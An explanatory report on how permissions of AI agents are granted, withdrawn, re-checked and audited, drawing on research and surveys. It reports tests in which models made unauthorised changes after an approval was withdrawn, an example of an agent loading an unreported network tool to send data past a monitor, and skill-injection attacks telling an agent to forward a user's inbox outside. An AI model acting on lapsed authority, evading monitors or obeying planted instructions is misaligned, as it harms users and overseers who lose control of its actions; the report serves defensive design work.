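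The service also has to find a single approval that meets every condition. Suppose Dana approves version 1 of draft 802. The assistant revises the draft, and Dana approves version 2 but then withdraws that second approval. If the mail server checks separately whether any approval is still in force and whether any approval names the current version, both checks pass, even though the only approval still in force covers version 1.

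Santos-Grueiro tested how five models behave when their authority changes during a task. The instructions allowed a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through each run, the owner withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on. The agent either got no signal, got a notice, or had a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how many runs ended with an unauthorised change when the service didn't check authority itself:

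| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

(Claude Fable 5 has fewer runs because its provider refused some requests.)

The first column partly reflects changes that the agents had no way to discover. But in 14 of each model's 36 runs without a signal, the agent could have discovered the change with its ordinary tools. GPT-5.6 Sol still made an unauthorised change in 8 of those 14. It did much better with the status tool because it checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs. The other models checked in at most half of theirs.

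Notices clearly help, but they can arrive too late. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures with a notice, the model had requested the final action together with the preparation, before any notice could reach it. The mail server therefore has to check permissions itself. An agent can still continue its task after a refusal. In a separate test with coding agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Claude models lost permission to publish to a live system in 12 cases without being notified. The service refused every attempt, and in 11 cases the agent then published to a test system instead, which its instructions allowed.

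### Expiry, lookup and dependent tokens

Many services see only a token and can't check Dana's approval directly. A firm can end the access that a token gives in several ways:

| Method | When a withdrawal takes effect | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | when the last token runs out | existing tokens keep working until then |
| Central lookup | at the next request | every request depends on the central service |
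| Cancelling dependent tokens | at the next use of a cancelled token | someone has to track which tokens depend on which approval |

Letting a permission expire is the simplest way to withdraw it, because the firm only has to stop renewing the token. The agent keeps its access until then, and how long that lasts depends on the service. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a broker, a program that obtains short-lived credentials for agents' actions. Its credentials for Kubernetes last 60 seconds, but the minimum for Amazon's cloud service is 900 seconds, or fifteen minutes. An assistant that sent one reply every ten seconds could send 90 in that time. The broker therefore also restricts what each credential can do.

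With central lookup, the mail server checks the token with another service before each action. If that service fails, the mail server has to either refuse all mail or send it unchecked. Dana could also withdraw her approval after the lookup but before the mail server acts.

Santos-Grueiro's design for separate services closes this gap with a reservation, a single-use permission for one exact action. But the reservation remains usable after a withdrawal. If it lasts for time τ and each service's clock is wrong by at most ε, the mail server can accept it up to τ + 2ε after its issue. With a 30-second reservation and clocks accurate to one second, that is 32 seconds. To stop it sooner, the approval service must be able to cancel reservations, or the two services must coordinate more closely.

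*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) puts an intermediary between the agent and the user's accounts. The agent starts with no permissions, and the user approves them as they are needed. The intermediary keeps the account credentials and checks every tool call against what the user has approved. According to Zhou and Zhang, if the user withdraws an authorisation, MiniScope also cancels the session tokens that depend on it. Dana wouldn't have to find those tokens herself, and the assistant would have no copy of her credentials to use instead.

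In Zhu and colleagues' tests, MiniScope added 1% to 6% to the running time of an ordinary agent. Its permissions follow OAuth scopes, so Dana could withdraw the assistant's permission to send any email but could not block it from writing to one particular customer. MiniScope also covers only single agents. Systems in which agents delegate to one another need a way to work out which other agents lose access when one agent's permission is withdrawn.

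### Withdrawing one of several delegations

Suppose the firm gives its support and billing assistants access to an archive of past translations. Both pass this access on to a translation agent, which passes it to a checking agent at an outside agency:

```
                  firm
                /      \
  support assistant   billing assistant
                \      /
           translation agent
                   |
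            checking agent
```

The support team then stops using the translation agent and withdraws its delegation:

```
                  firm
                /      \
  support assistant   billing assistant
                       /
           translation agent
                   |
            checking agent
```

The translation agent should keep its access, because the billing assistant still authorises it. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, turn this into a general rule, under which an agent keeps its access as long as at least one valid path connects it to a trusted starting point, here the firm. If *G* is the graph, *e* the withdrawn delegation and reach(*G*) the set of agents with a valid path, the agents that lose access are

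*lost*(*e*) = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* without *e*).

Applied to the original graph, the rule gives these results:

| Withdrawn delegation | Agents that lose access |
|---|---|
| support assistant → translation agent | none |
| billing assistant → translation agent | none |
| both of these together | translation agent and checking agent |
| translation agent → checking agent | checking agent |

Simpler methods cancel either too much or too little. Cancelling everything below a withdrawn delegation would cut off the translation and checking agents while the billing team still needed them. Cancelling only the agents in the firm's own records would miss the checking agent when both delegations end, because it belongs to another organisation.

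A system also has to consider simultaneous withdrawals together. If it handled the withdrawal of each delegation to the translation agent separately against the original graph, it would find each time that the other path was still valid, and no agent would lose access. In random graphs, Liu and colleagues found that combining separate results missed at least one agent that should have lost access in about 21% of cases.

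The researchers also replayed 1,960 withdrawals in workflows built with LangGraph, a framework for connecting agents. Cancelling everything below the withdrawn delegation gave the right result in 35.7% of cases, and staying within one organisation's records did so in 49.0%. VERA was right every time, but a result counted as right if it agreed with VERA's own formula. The researchers designed the workflows, so the percentages depend on how often those workflows shared agents. Sharing seems to be common in practice, since 31 of 47 workflow graphs extracted from public applications contained a component with more than one parent.

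In VERA, each organisation signs its delegations and withdrawals, so another organisation can check the resulting permissions without asking a central service. The check takes about half a second for a graph of 2,000 agents, and a service runs it when a withdrawal arrives instead of at every tool call. However, VERA doesn't deliver withdrawal notices, and a service that hasn't received one will continue to accept the old delegation.

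The rule also suits only some reasons for withdrawing access. If an attacker has taken over the translation agent, the firm should cancel the agent itself, even if others still authorise it. The rule would be wrong for a permission that needs two signatures, because the permission would stay valid with only one. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such policies need a different formula.

### When a tool changes

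A permission can become unsuitable without any edit to the policy, because the thing it refers to has changed. Santos-Grueiro examined 17 published security flaws, all since fixed, in which an agent product did something that the user's approval or the operator's policy didn't cover. In five, the approval still applied after the thing approved had changed. In the coding tool Cursor, for example, a user's approval of an MCP server still counted after someone had edited the command that started the server. The agent program OpenClaw ran an approved script after someone had rewritten it.

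Changes to remote tools are harder to notice because the code runs on someone else's server. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) gives the example of a tool that changes a computer's wallpaper every day. The user lets it access the internet and set the wallpaper. Weeks later, its provider changes it to search the user's documents for financial information and upload what it finds. The tool's name and version number stay the same, so the user is not asked to approve it again.

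Their proposal, the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, would extend MCP with signed and versioned tool definitions. A definition includes the tool's name, description, expected arguments and required permissions. When the client, the part of the host program that talks to the tool's server, receives one, it does the following:

1. It checks the provider's signature and rejects the tool if the signature is invalid.
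2. If the tool is new, it asks the user for approval and stores the version number and a hash, a short value computed from the definition's contents.
3. If the version number has risen, it asks again.
4. If the version is the same but the hash differs, it reports possible tampering and asks again.

The definition can also include a hash of the tool's interface, so that changes to the interface require a new version. But the signature shows only who published the definition, not what the server does. The provider of the wallpaper tool could start copying documents without changing the definition or interface, and the client would not ask for approval again. To prevent or detect this, the firm would have to restrict the tool's access to files or monitor the data it sends. Asking for approval of every new version also adds to the prompts that people tend to approve without reading.

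MCP's current authorisation standard relies on coarse scopes, which Zhou and Zhang contrast with the more specific limits in proposals such as ETDI. A token with the scope `mail:draft` doesn't record which version of the drafting tool Dana approved, so it can still work after the mail provider changes that tool.

### When the agent changes

The same problem arises when the agent itself changes. The firm might replace the assistant's language model, or the assistant might install a plugin or save a new rule in its memory. Surapani and colleagues suggest tying credentials to a hash of the agent's configuration, including its model, instructions, tools and memory, so that any change invalidates the credentials.

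Requiring an exact match is safe but strict. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) notes that this rule also rejects a new version that can do less than the old one. If the match included the assistant's memory, the assistant would lose its permissions each time it recorded a customer's preferred greeting.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, proposed a more flexible rule in July. Each grant contains two limits that stay fixed until the user issues a new one:

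- **The transition envelope** lists the kinds of change after which the grant remains valid. Any other change suspends it, even if the agent's next action is harmless.
- **The ceiling**, *B*, is the largest set of effects that the grant can ever allow.

Zhang and Zhang distinguish six overlapping classes of change:

| Class | Example in Dana's office | Why the old grant may no longer fit |
|---|---|---|
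| Control | the firm switches to another language model | the assistant may choose different actions |
| Tools | the records tool gets network access | the same call may do more |
| Delegation | the assistant starts a new sub-agent | the user never assessed the sub-agent |
| Task phase | the assistant moves from drafting to sending | the next action has more serious consequences |
| Trust | text from an email becomes a rule in memory | an outsider may influence later tasks |
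| Enforcement | someone turns off the check on recipients | the grant relied on that check |

The firm might accept a new sub-agent but not a new model. It would then have to issue a new grant before updating the assistant's model. This would close the gap in ARBAC97, where an agent keeps its role after losing the "Tested agent" status that the role required.

Below the ceiling, the agent's active permissions can change during the task. They can shrink at any time, but the grant specifies what evidence is necessary before they can grow. If the system proposes the set *P*<sub>prop</sub>, the active permissions become

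*P* = *P*<sub>prop</sub> ∩ *B*.

For example, the assistant might start with permission only to draft, and get permission to send after Dana has accepted 200 drafts without corrections. This could reduce ordinary mistakes, but it is weak protection against an attacker, because a hijacked assistant could write 200 good drafts first. The firm should therefore cap the permissions the assistant can ever gain at what it would accept a hijacked assistant having. A limit below that cap is secure only if raising it requires something the assistant can't produce, such as a manager's signature.

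Zhang and Zhang prove that the agent can't exceed the ceiling, however much it changes. If an external monitor checks every action and correctly identifies its possible effects, then

actual effects ⊆ requested effects ⊆ *P* ⊆ *B*.

The proof fails if the monitor does not detect a change. In Zhang and Zhang's example, a coding agent is allowed to run tests but not to use the network. Its software loads a new network tool without notifying the monitor, and the agent then runs a test that sends its output to an outside server. The monitor detects only a permitted test. Changes that are each on the approved list can also combine to open a new route, a problem Zhang and Zhang leave unsolved.

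They present proofs but no test results, so it is unclear how often routine updates would suspend a useful grant. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* adds rules for replacing or copying an agent. The new versions share whatever authority is left instead of each getting a full copy, and the old version loses its authority at the handover. Restoring an earlier version doesn't restore its old grant.

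### Permissions that outlast their purpose

Even if neither the tool nor the agent changes, the task moves on. The assistant may need the delivery history to answer one complaint and then keep access to it for the rest of the day. *CreepScope* (2026) measures this leftover access. If *A*<sub>t</sub> is the set of permissions the agent can use at step *t*, and *P*<sub>j</sub> the smallest set it needs at step *j*, the access it no longer has any use for is

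*A*<sub>t</sub> \ (*P*<sub>t</sub> ∪ *P*<sub>t+1</sub> ∪ … ∪ *P*<sub>T</sub>),

where *T* is the last step. The calculation requires a workflow whose remaining steps are known. That works in a simulation, but an assistant that chooses its steps as it goes may not know whether the next complaint will also involve a late delivery.

One practical solution is to tie a permission to part of the task. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes a coding agent that must pass a timeout setting from one file to another. The agent starts with access to the first file and its test. When it asks for the second file, a system called PORTICO checks the request against a prewritten rule, which the agent can choose but not create. PORTICO later revokes the extra access. Zhang and Zhang similarly suggest removing any permission the agent hasn't used for a set number of steps or since the last phase of the task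 ended.

Removing access early can be inconvenient if the agent needs it again. Progent would treat restoring it as a widening of permissions and ask for approval. Zhang and Zhang's proposal could restore the permission without a new grant if it were below the ceiling and the evidence condition held. That makes early removal less disruptive, but a hijacked agent might get the permission back.

Preferences can also turn into permissions. Ding and colleagues describe research on agents that remember their users' habits, in which a preference for quick checkouts can gradually become permission to skip purchase confirmations. People are unlikely to think of withdrawing this permission because nobody granted it.

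In a June 2026 survey of 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, Ding and colleagues found mechanisms for granting and checking permissions but almost none for revoking them during use, letting them lapse with age, or verifying that an action had current authority. Only 72 of the works dealt with authority, and 27 offered any way to roll back a change. These counts partly reflect the choice of literature, since many of the works are about memory, and Ding and colleagues don't claim to cover everything.

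Several proposals for withdrawing or re-checking permissions, including VERA and the transition envelope, appeared after the survey. They are still mostly prototypes and formal models. For now, a firm that uses ordinary OAuth tokens would have to set short expiry times and review its agents' permissions itself.

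## Recording changes to what an agent may do

To review its agents' permissions, a firm has to know what they are and why it granted them. For every change, someone who had no part in it should be able to find out:

- what the agent could do before and after the change
- who asked for it, who approved it and on what grounds
- how long it lasts
- which later actions relied on it

### Declarations, policies and logs

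The answers are usually spread over three documents, which are easy to confuse:

| Document | What it contains | Example in Dana's office |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | what a tool or agent needs in order to work | version 3.2 of the mail tool can save and send drafts |
| Policy | what the firm allows, with a new version number after each change | version 15 lets the assistant send some replies |
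| Decision log | each request and its outcome | the mail server let the assistant send draft 802 |

The change record gives the reason one version of the policy replaced another. A declaration doesn't grant permission, and a policy doesn't show what the assistant did.

Version numbers link these documents. When Dana gives the assistant a task, her grant gets a number and a version, and it cites the current policy and the declarations of the tools involved. Each log entry cites the grant. An auditor can start with one email and trace it to grant 212, version 1, then to version 15 of the policy, and then to the record of the change that produced version 15.

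Each operation also needs a fixed identifier, like the order number that lets a supplier recognise a repeated order:

| Time | Operation | Event | Grant | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:30 | 9107 | the assistant asks to send draft 802 | 212, version 1 | allow |
| 10:31 | 9107 | the connection times out | | |
| 10:32 | 9107 | the assistant asks again | 212, version 1 | allow, but the server finds that it sent the draft at 10:30 |

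Without the number 9107, an auditor might conclude that the customer got two replies.

The log also makes it possible to find every action that relied on a change. Let *P* be the old policy and *Log* the set of requests that the enforcement point has allowed since the change. The firm can test each of these requests against the old policy:

*relied* = {*a* ∈ *Log* : *a* ∉ *Allow*(*P*)}.

For the assistant's new permission, the test returns every reply the assistant sent but none of the drafts it saved, because the old policy already allowed saving drafts. The test works only if the log contains each call's arguments and the values the server used to check the conditions.

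### A record of the right to send

Suppose the firm decides to let the assistant send routine replies for three months. A complete record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | record 31, from policy version 14 to version 15 |
| Principal | the support team's assistant, acting for a logged-in clerk who may send mail; no sub-agents |
| Interface | the sending function of the mail tool, version 3.2 |
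| Operation and resource | send an existing draft from the shared mailbox |
| Conditions | 9:00 to 17:00 on working days; only to the address in the record of the customer who complained; only drafts whose sources give them the label "ordinary"; at most 50 replies a day |
| Old rule | the assistant may not send mail |
| New rule | the assistant may send a draft if all the conditions hold |
| Related change | an exception for this assistant to the rule that no agent may both draft and send |
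| Paths added | three: from the mailbox, the customer records and the wiki to outgoing mail |
| Requested by | the support manager, 14 December 2026 |
| Grounds | Dana sent 387 of the last 400 drafts unchanged, and customers wait a day for simple answers |
| Accepted risk | a wrong label could let another customer's details into a reply |
| Approved by | the intent architect and the policy auditor, 5 January 2027; the chief security officer for the exception |
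| In force | 11 January to 9 April 2027, or until the assistant's model or the mail tool changes |
| Rollback | either approver can remove the new rule and the exception; existing tokens expire within 15 minutes; the assistant saves drafts and Dana sends them |

Readers need the old rule to see that the change widens the assistant's permissions. The number of added paths shows that the approvers considered what the assistant can read as well as the sending tool. The related change is easy to leave out because it concerns a different rule. The record contains an exception to the separation rule for one agent, not a repeal. If the chief security officer had repealed the rule altogether, an administrator could also have let the marketing team's assistant both draft and send.

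The rollback entry removes specific rules instead of restoring version 14. Suppose the firm bans attachments in version 16. Restoring version 14 would stop the assistant from sending mail, but it would also lift that ban. The policy should record who wrote each rule, so that nobody can remove another party's restriction by mistake.

### What "mail permission: on" leaves out

A settings page might reduce all of this to "mail permission: on". Suppose that in March, customer 5120 complains that a reply contained someone else's address. There are several possible causes, and each needs a different remedy:

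| Cause | What the full records show | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The rule was too wide | the reply met every condition, and the conditions didn't cover other customers' details | the approvers narrow the rule |
| The label was wrong | the server allowed the reply because the draft had the label "ordinary" | engineers correct the labelling |
| The check failed | the policy forbade the reply, but the server sent it | engineers repair the server |
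| Dana sent the reply | the log names only Dana | the support manager talks to Dana |

An auditor can't distinguish between them from the setting alone. It contains only the current value, so it doesn't show whether the assistant had permission on the day of the reply. Someone might have switched the permission on yesterday, or switched it off after the reply and on again later. The setting also doesn't show whether the permission covers all recipients, when it ends, or whether anyone considered that the assistant can read customer records.

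### The World Economic Forum's profile

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (May 2026), written with the consultancy Capgemini, proposes a standard form for such records, the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP). Developers already write "agent cards", which describe an agent's components, tools and intended behaviour. The profile adds what an organisation has authorised the agent to do in one workflow, so an agent used in two workflows needs two profiles.

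| Section | Contents |
|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | the agent's purpose, its limits and a named owner |
| B. Operating context | workflow, users, systems, kinds of data and jurisdictions |
| C. Authority and consequential events | which actions the organisation permits, permits conditionally or prohibits |
| D. Controls and enforcement | how software enforces those limits |
| E. Evaluation evidence and promotion gates | the evidence needed for release and for any wider authority |
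| F. Monitoring, incidents and change log | what has happened and which versions came before |
| G. Sign-offs and re-authorisation | who approved, when they review it and what triggers a new approval |

Section C includes a register of actions with serious effects. For each action, the register lists why it matters, whether anyone can reverse it, what check must come first, who approves it and where to take problems. In Dana's office, sending a reply would be a conditional action that nobody can reverse.

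Each important change creates a new version of the profile, with a note of which sections changed and why. New tools, wider authority and incidents all require a new approval. When an organisation retires an agent, it revokes the agent's authority and records this in the profile, along with who has taken over the agent's tasks.

The profile therefore covers nearly everything in the firm's record, but it is weaker on connecting an approval to later actions. The World Economic Forum wants organisations to be able to reconstruct every consequential event, including which tools were used and who approved it, but lets them decide how a log entry refers to a version of the profile.

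The profile is still mainly a document for people to read, so Section C could prohibit replies after 17:00 while the mail server continued to send them. The Forum wants the profile to become a machine-readable policy, so that software could enforce it and show the differences between versions. The Forum developed the profile through workshops and interviews and gives no measurements of how well the profile works.

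### Manifests for agent skills

*SkillScope* (2026) describes agent skills as reusable packages that contain a description, written instructions and sometimes code. Dana's firm might install one for writing refund letters. Because a skill can influence both what an agent decides and what it does, *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each one declare the permissions it needs in a machine-readable manifest, as AgentBound does for tool servers.

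SkillGuard keeps three files:

- **The baseline policy** contains the default permissions for every session.
- **The skill manifest** contains the permissions that a skill declares.
- **The session state** contains the permissions that currently apply.

A SkillGuard permission entry records a type of action, such as reading files, and whether to allow it, deny it or ask the user. It can also contain limits, the time of the grant, an expiry time and a source. The source is the default policy, a named skill or a user's approval, so a reader can tell whether a permission came from a developer's declaration or a person's decision. If a user allows an action for the rest of the session, SkillGuard copies the original limits into the new entry so that the approval doesn't widen them.

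The format has no dedicated fields for the approver's name, the reason for the change or the previous rule. The session state also changes as the agent works, so a firm would have to save each version to know later what the agent could do at a given moment.

Pan and colleagues checked whether their list of permission types was complete by reading 1,260 skills from a public marketplace. Of these, 784 contained explicit instructions to use something that needs protection, such as a file or a web service. The list covered 1,407 of the 1,408 items they recorded, so a fixed list can name almost everything that skills openly use.

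Naming a permission is easier than limiting it. In attack tests on three coding agents with small models, the researchers planted malicious instructions in 50 skills:

| Measure | Without SkillGuard | With SkillGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded, instruction blended into the skill | 35.3% | 20.7% |
| Attacks that succeeded, obvious instruction | 36.7% | 18.0% |
| Ordinary tasks completed despite a blended instruction | 87.1% | 80.6% |

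The tests automatically approved every permission that a manifest declared, so a careful user might have stopped more attacks. Many of the attacks that were not stopped needed only declared permissions. In one, the planted text told the agent to forward every email in the inbox to an outside address "for monitoring". Forwarding the inbox required the same permissions as sending ordinary mail, which the email skill's manifest already declared.

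A firm shouldn't copy a skill's manifest into its policy. The manifest shows that the skill sends mail, but the firm has to decide to whom, how often and with what content. Pan and colleagues compare manifests to software bills of materials, which list the components of a program. Such a list helps a buyer judge a product, but the buyer still has to decide how to use it.

### What belongs in the decision log

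Surapani and colleagues set out what a log needs to contain about each tool call. For operation 9107, the entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Dana's request to answer today's complaints |
| Authority | grant 212, version 1, with its limits and expiry |
| Inputs | draft 802, customer 4411; address removed |
| Output | the mail server accepted the message |
| Delegation chain at the time | Dana, then the assistant |
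| Policy decision | allowed under rule 6 of version 15 |
| Origin of the data | the customer's email and the delivery record |

Recording the purpose and the delegation chain prevents what the review calls the attribution gap, in which a request has a valid credential but nobody can trace it to a task that a person authorised. Such a request is harder to notice than one with no credential, because it passes every technical check. The gap can arise at any handover, for instance if a sub-agent summarises its task and leaves out who asked for it.

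Digital signatures can strengthen both the log and the change record. A signature shows that someone with the policy auditor's key approved version 15, but not that the auditor understood that the assistant could now send text based on customer records. Surapani and colleagues regard proving such understanding as an open problem that more cryptography can't solve. The firm can at least store exactly what the approvers saw when they signed.

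The assistant must also have no way to edit the log, or a hijacked assistant could erase the evidence. A common protection is a hash chain, in which each entry's hash also depends on the one before. If *e*<sub>i</sub> is entry number *i* and *H* is the hash function, then

*h*<sub>i</sub> = *H*(*h*<sub>i−1</sub>, *e*<sub>i</sub>).

In a hash chain, changing one old entry changes every hash after it. An attacker who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the firm should regularly store the latest hash somewhere else. The chain also can't reveal an action that was never logged, such as a message sent through an unchecked route.

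### Private data and missing reasons

A log with every field filled in would contain customers' emails, addresses and perhaps login tokens, which would make it a valuable target. An employee with no access to customer records might also read these details in the log, bypassing the firm's own access rules. Surapani and colleagues recommend encrypting sensitive fields, restricting access by purpose and limiting how long the firm keeps the data. They regard the balance between complete logs and privacy as unsettled, especially when several organisations need to combine their records.

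In Dana's office, the log could identify draft 802 by its number and include a hash of its text, while the text stays in the mailbox under the usual access rules. An auditor with access to both could check that nobody had changed the draft. An ordinary hash gives little protection to short or predictable values, such as a phone number, because an attacker can hash every possibility and compare the results with the one in the log. A keyed function such as HMAC prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

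Removing too much from a log entry makes the decision hard to check. If the entry contains only "send mail: allowed", nobody can tell which rule applied or whether the server used correct information. The customer's address may have changed since January, so checking the decision against today's record could give the wrong answer. If the firm keeps old versions of the customer record, the log can cite the version the server used instead of storing the address.

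The enforcement point should supply the reason for a decision, as a rule number and the result of each condition. The assistant's explanation may also be useful, but a hijacked assistant can write a convincing false one, so the log should keep the assistant's explanation in a separate field.

The record of a refusal should also give the reason. If the server blocks a reply to customer 4411, Dana should be able to see that the recipient's address didn't match the customer record, and where that address came from. Surapani and colleagues would then let her allow the call once, narrow the assistant's permission or confirm the refusal.

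Recording the full origin of every piece of data takes a lot of resources when a task involves dozens of calls and thousands of documents. One option in the review is to keep the full history for high-risk actions and a summary for the rest. A firm that does this has to decide beforehand which actions are high-risk, and a search that looked harmless may turn out to be the source of a leak.

### Legal duties and standards

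The European Union's AI Act requires some of this logging, only for high-risk systems. According to Surapani and colleagues, Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime so that people can trace what happened. Article 14 requires that people can oversee and interrupt the systems. Providers must also keep the logs and make them available to the authorities.

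Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its purpose. The areas covered include employment, education, essential services and critical infrastructure. An assistant that answers complaints about parcels probably falls outside them. If the firm used it to sort job applications, it might count as high-risk, although the Act exempts some narrow procedural and preparatory tasks unless the system profiles people.

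The Act requires traceability but doesn't prescribe grant versions, hash chains or any other design. An event log could also be an incomplete record of permissions. It might include every reply the assistant sent but not who had allowed it to send them.

In the US, a concept paper on agent identity from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence notes that companies' audit systems weren't designed for chains of agents, and calls for logs that agents can't tamper with. The paper is not binding. An internet draft called AI Agent Authentication and Authorization also covers audit obligations, but it is an individual proposal that no working group has adopted.

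Surapani and colleagues reviewed the relevant standards on 16 August 2026 and found that no single standard, or compatible set of standards, covered identity, delegation, enforcement and audit together. Records are hardest to combine when agents from different organisations work on one task, because each organisation keeps its own log.

### How many organisations can audit their agents

*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reported in October that 70% of organisations let AI act without human sign-off and that only 49% can audit every action an agent takes. *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) attributes both figures to a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in ten markets. Illumio, which published the survey, sells software to limit the spread of security breaches, partly by restricting which systems can reach each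 other, so it benefits if companies worry about agents with too much access.

The 70% figure counts organisations that let AI make at least one type of decision that would have required human approval a year earlier. People may still approve everything else. The 49% figure is the respondents' own judgment, and the question's wording clearly matters, because 84% said they had visibility into how AI systems access their data and systems.

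The two figures also don't show exactly how many organisations have handed decisions to AI without being able to audit every action. If both cover all respondents, the share is between 21% and 51%, because 70% have handed over decisions and 49% can audit every action.

Only 25% of respondents named a defined list of permitted actions as one of their two main controls. The survey also found that 26% were comfortable letting AI grant or revoke access without supervision, so in their organisations the "approved by" field might contain the name of another AI system.

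Other surveys used different questions. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* reports on one that the research firm EMA ran with Cequence, which sells protection for AI agents. IDM's *AI Agent Security Gaps Widen* reports on one by the data-security company Rubrik. *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers research by Palo Alto Networks, another security company. Surapani and colleagues cite a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata.

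| Survey | Finding | Share of organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Illumio | can see and audit every action an agent takes | 49% |
| Cequence and EMA | can't easily produce a complete 30-day audit trail for a particular agent | 46% |
| Palo Alto Networks | struggle to retrace agents' actions | 40% |
| Cloud Security Alliance and Strata | can trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all environments | 28% |
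| Rubrik | have full visibility of the agents they run | 23% |

Rubrik's researchers think even 23% is probably too high. Security companies paid for most of these surveys, and the answers rely on what managers believe about their own systems. Even so, the surveys consistently show that a large share of organisations can't fully reconstruct what their agents did. None of the figures measures how many could show what an agent was allowed to do on a particular day, or who had approved it.
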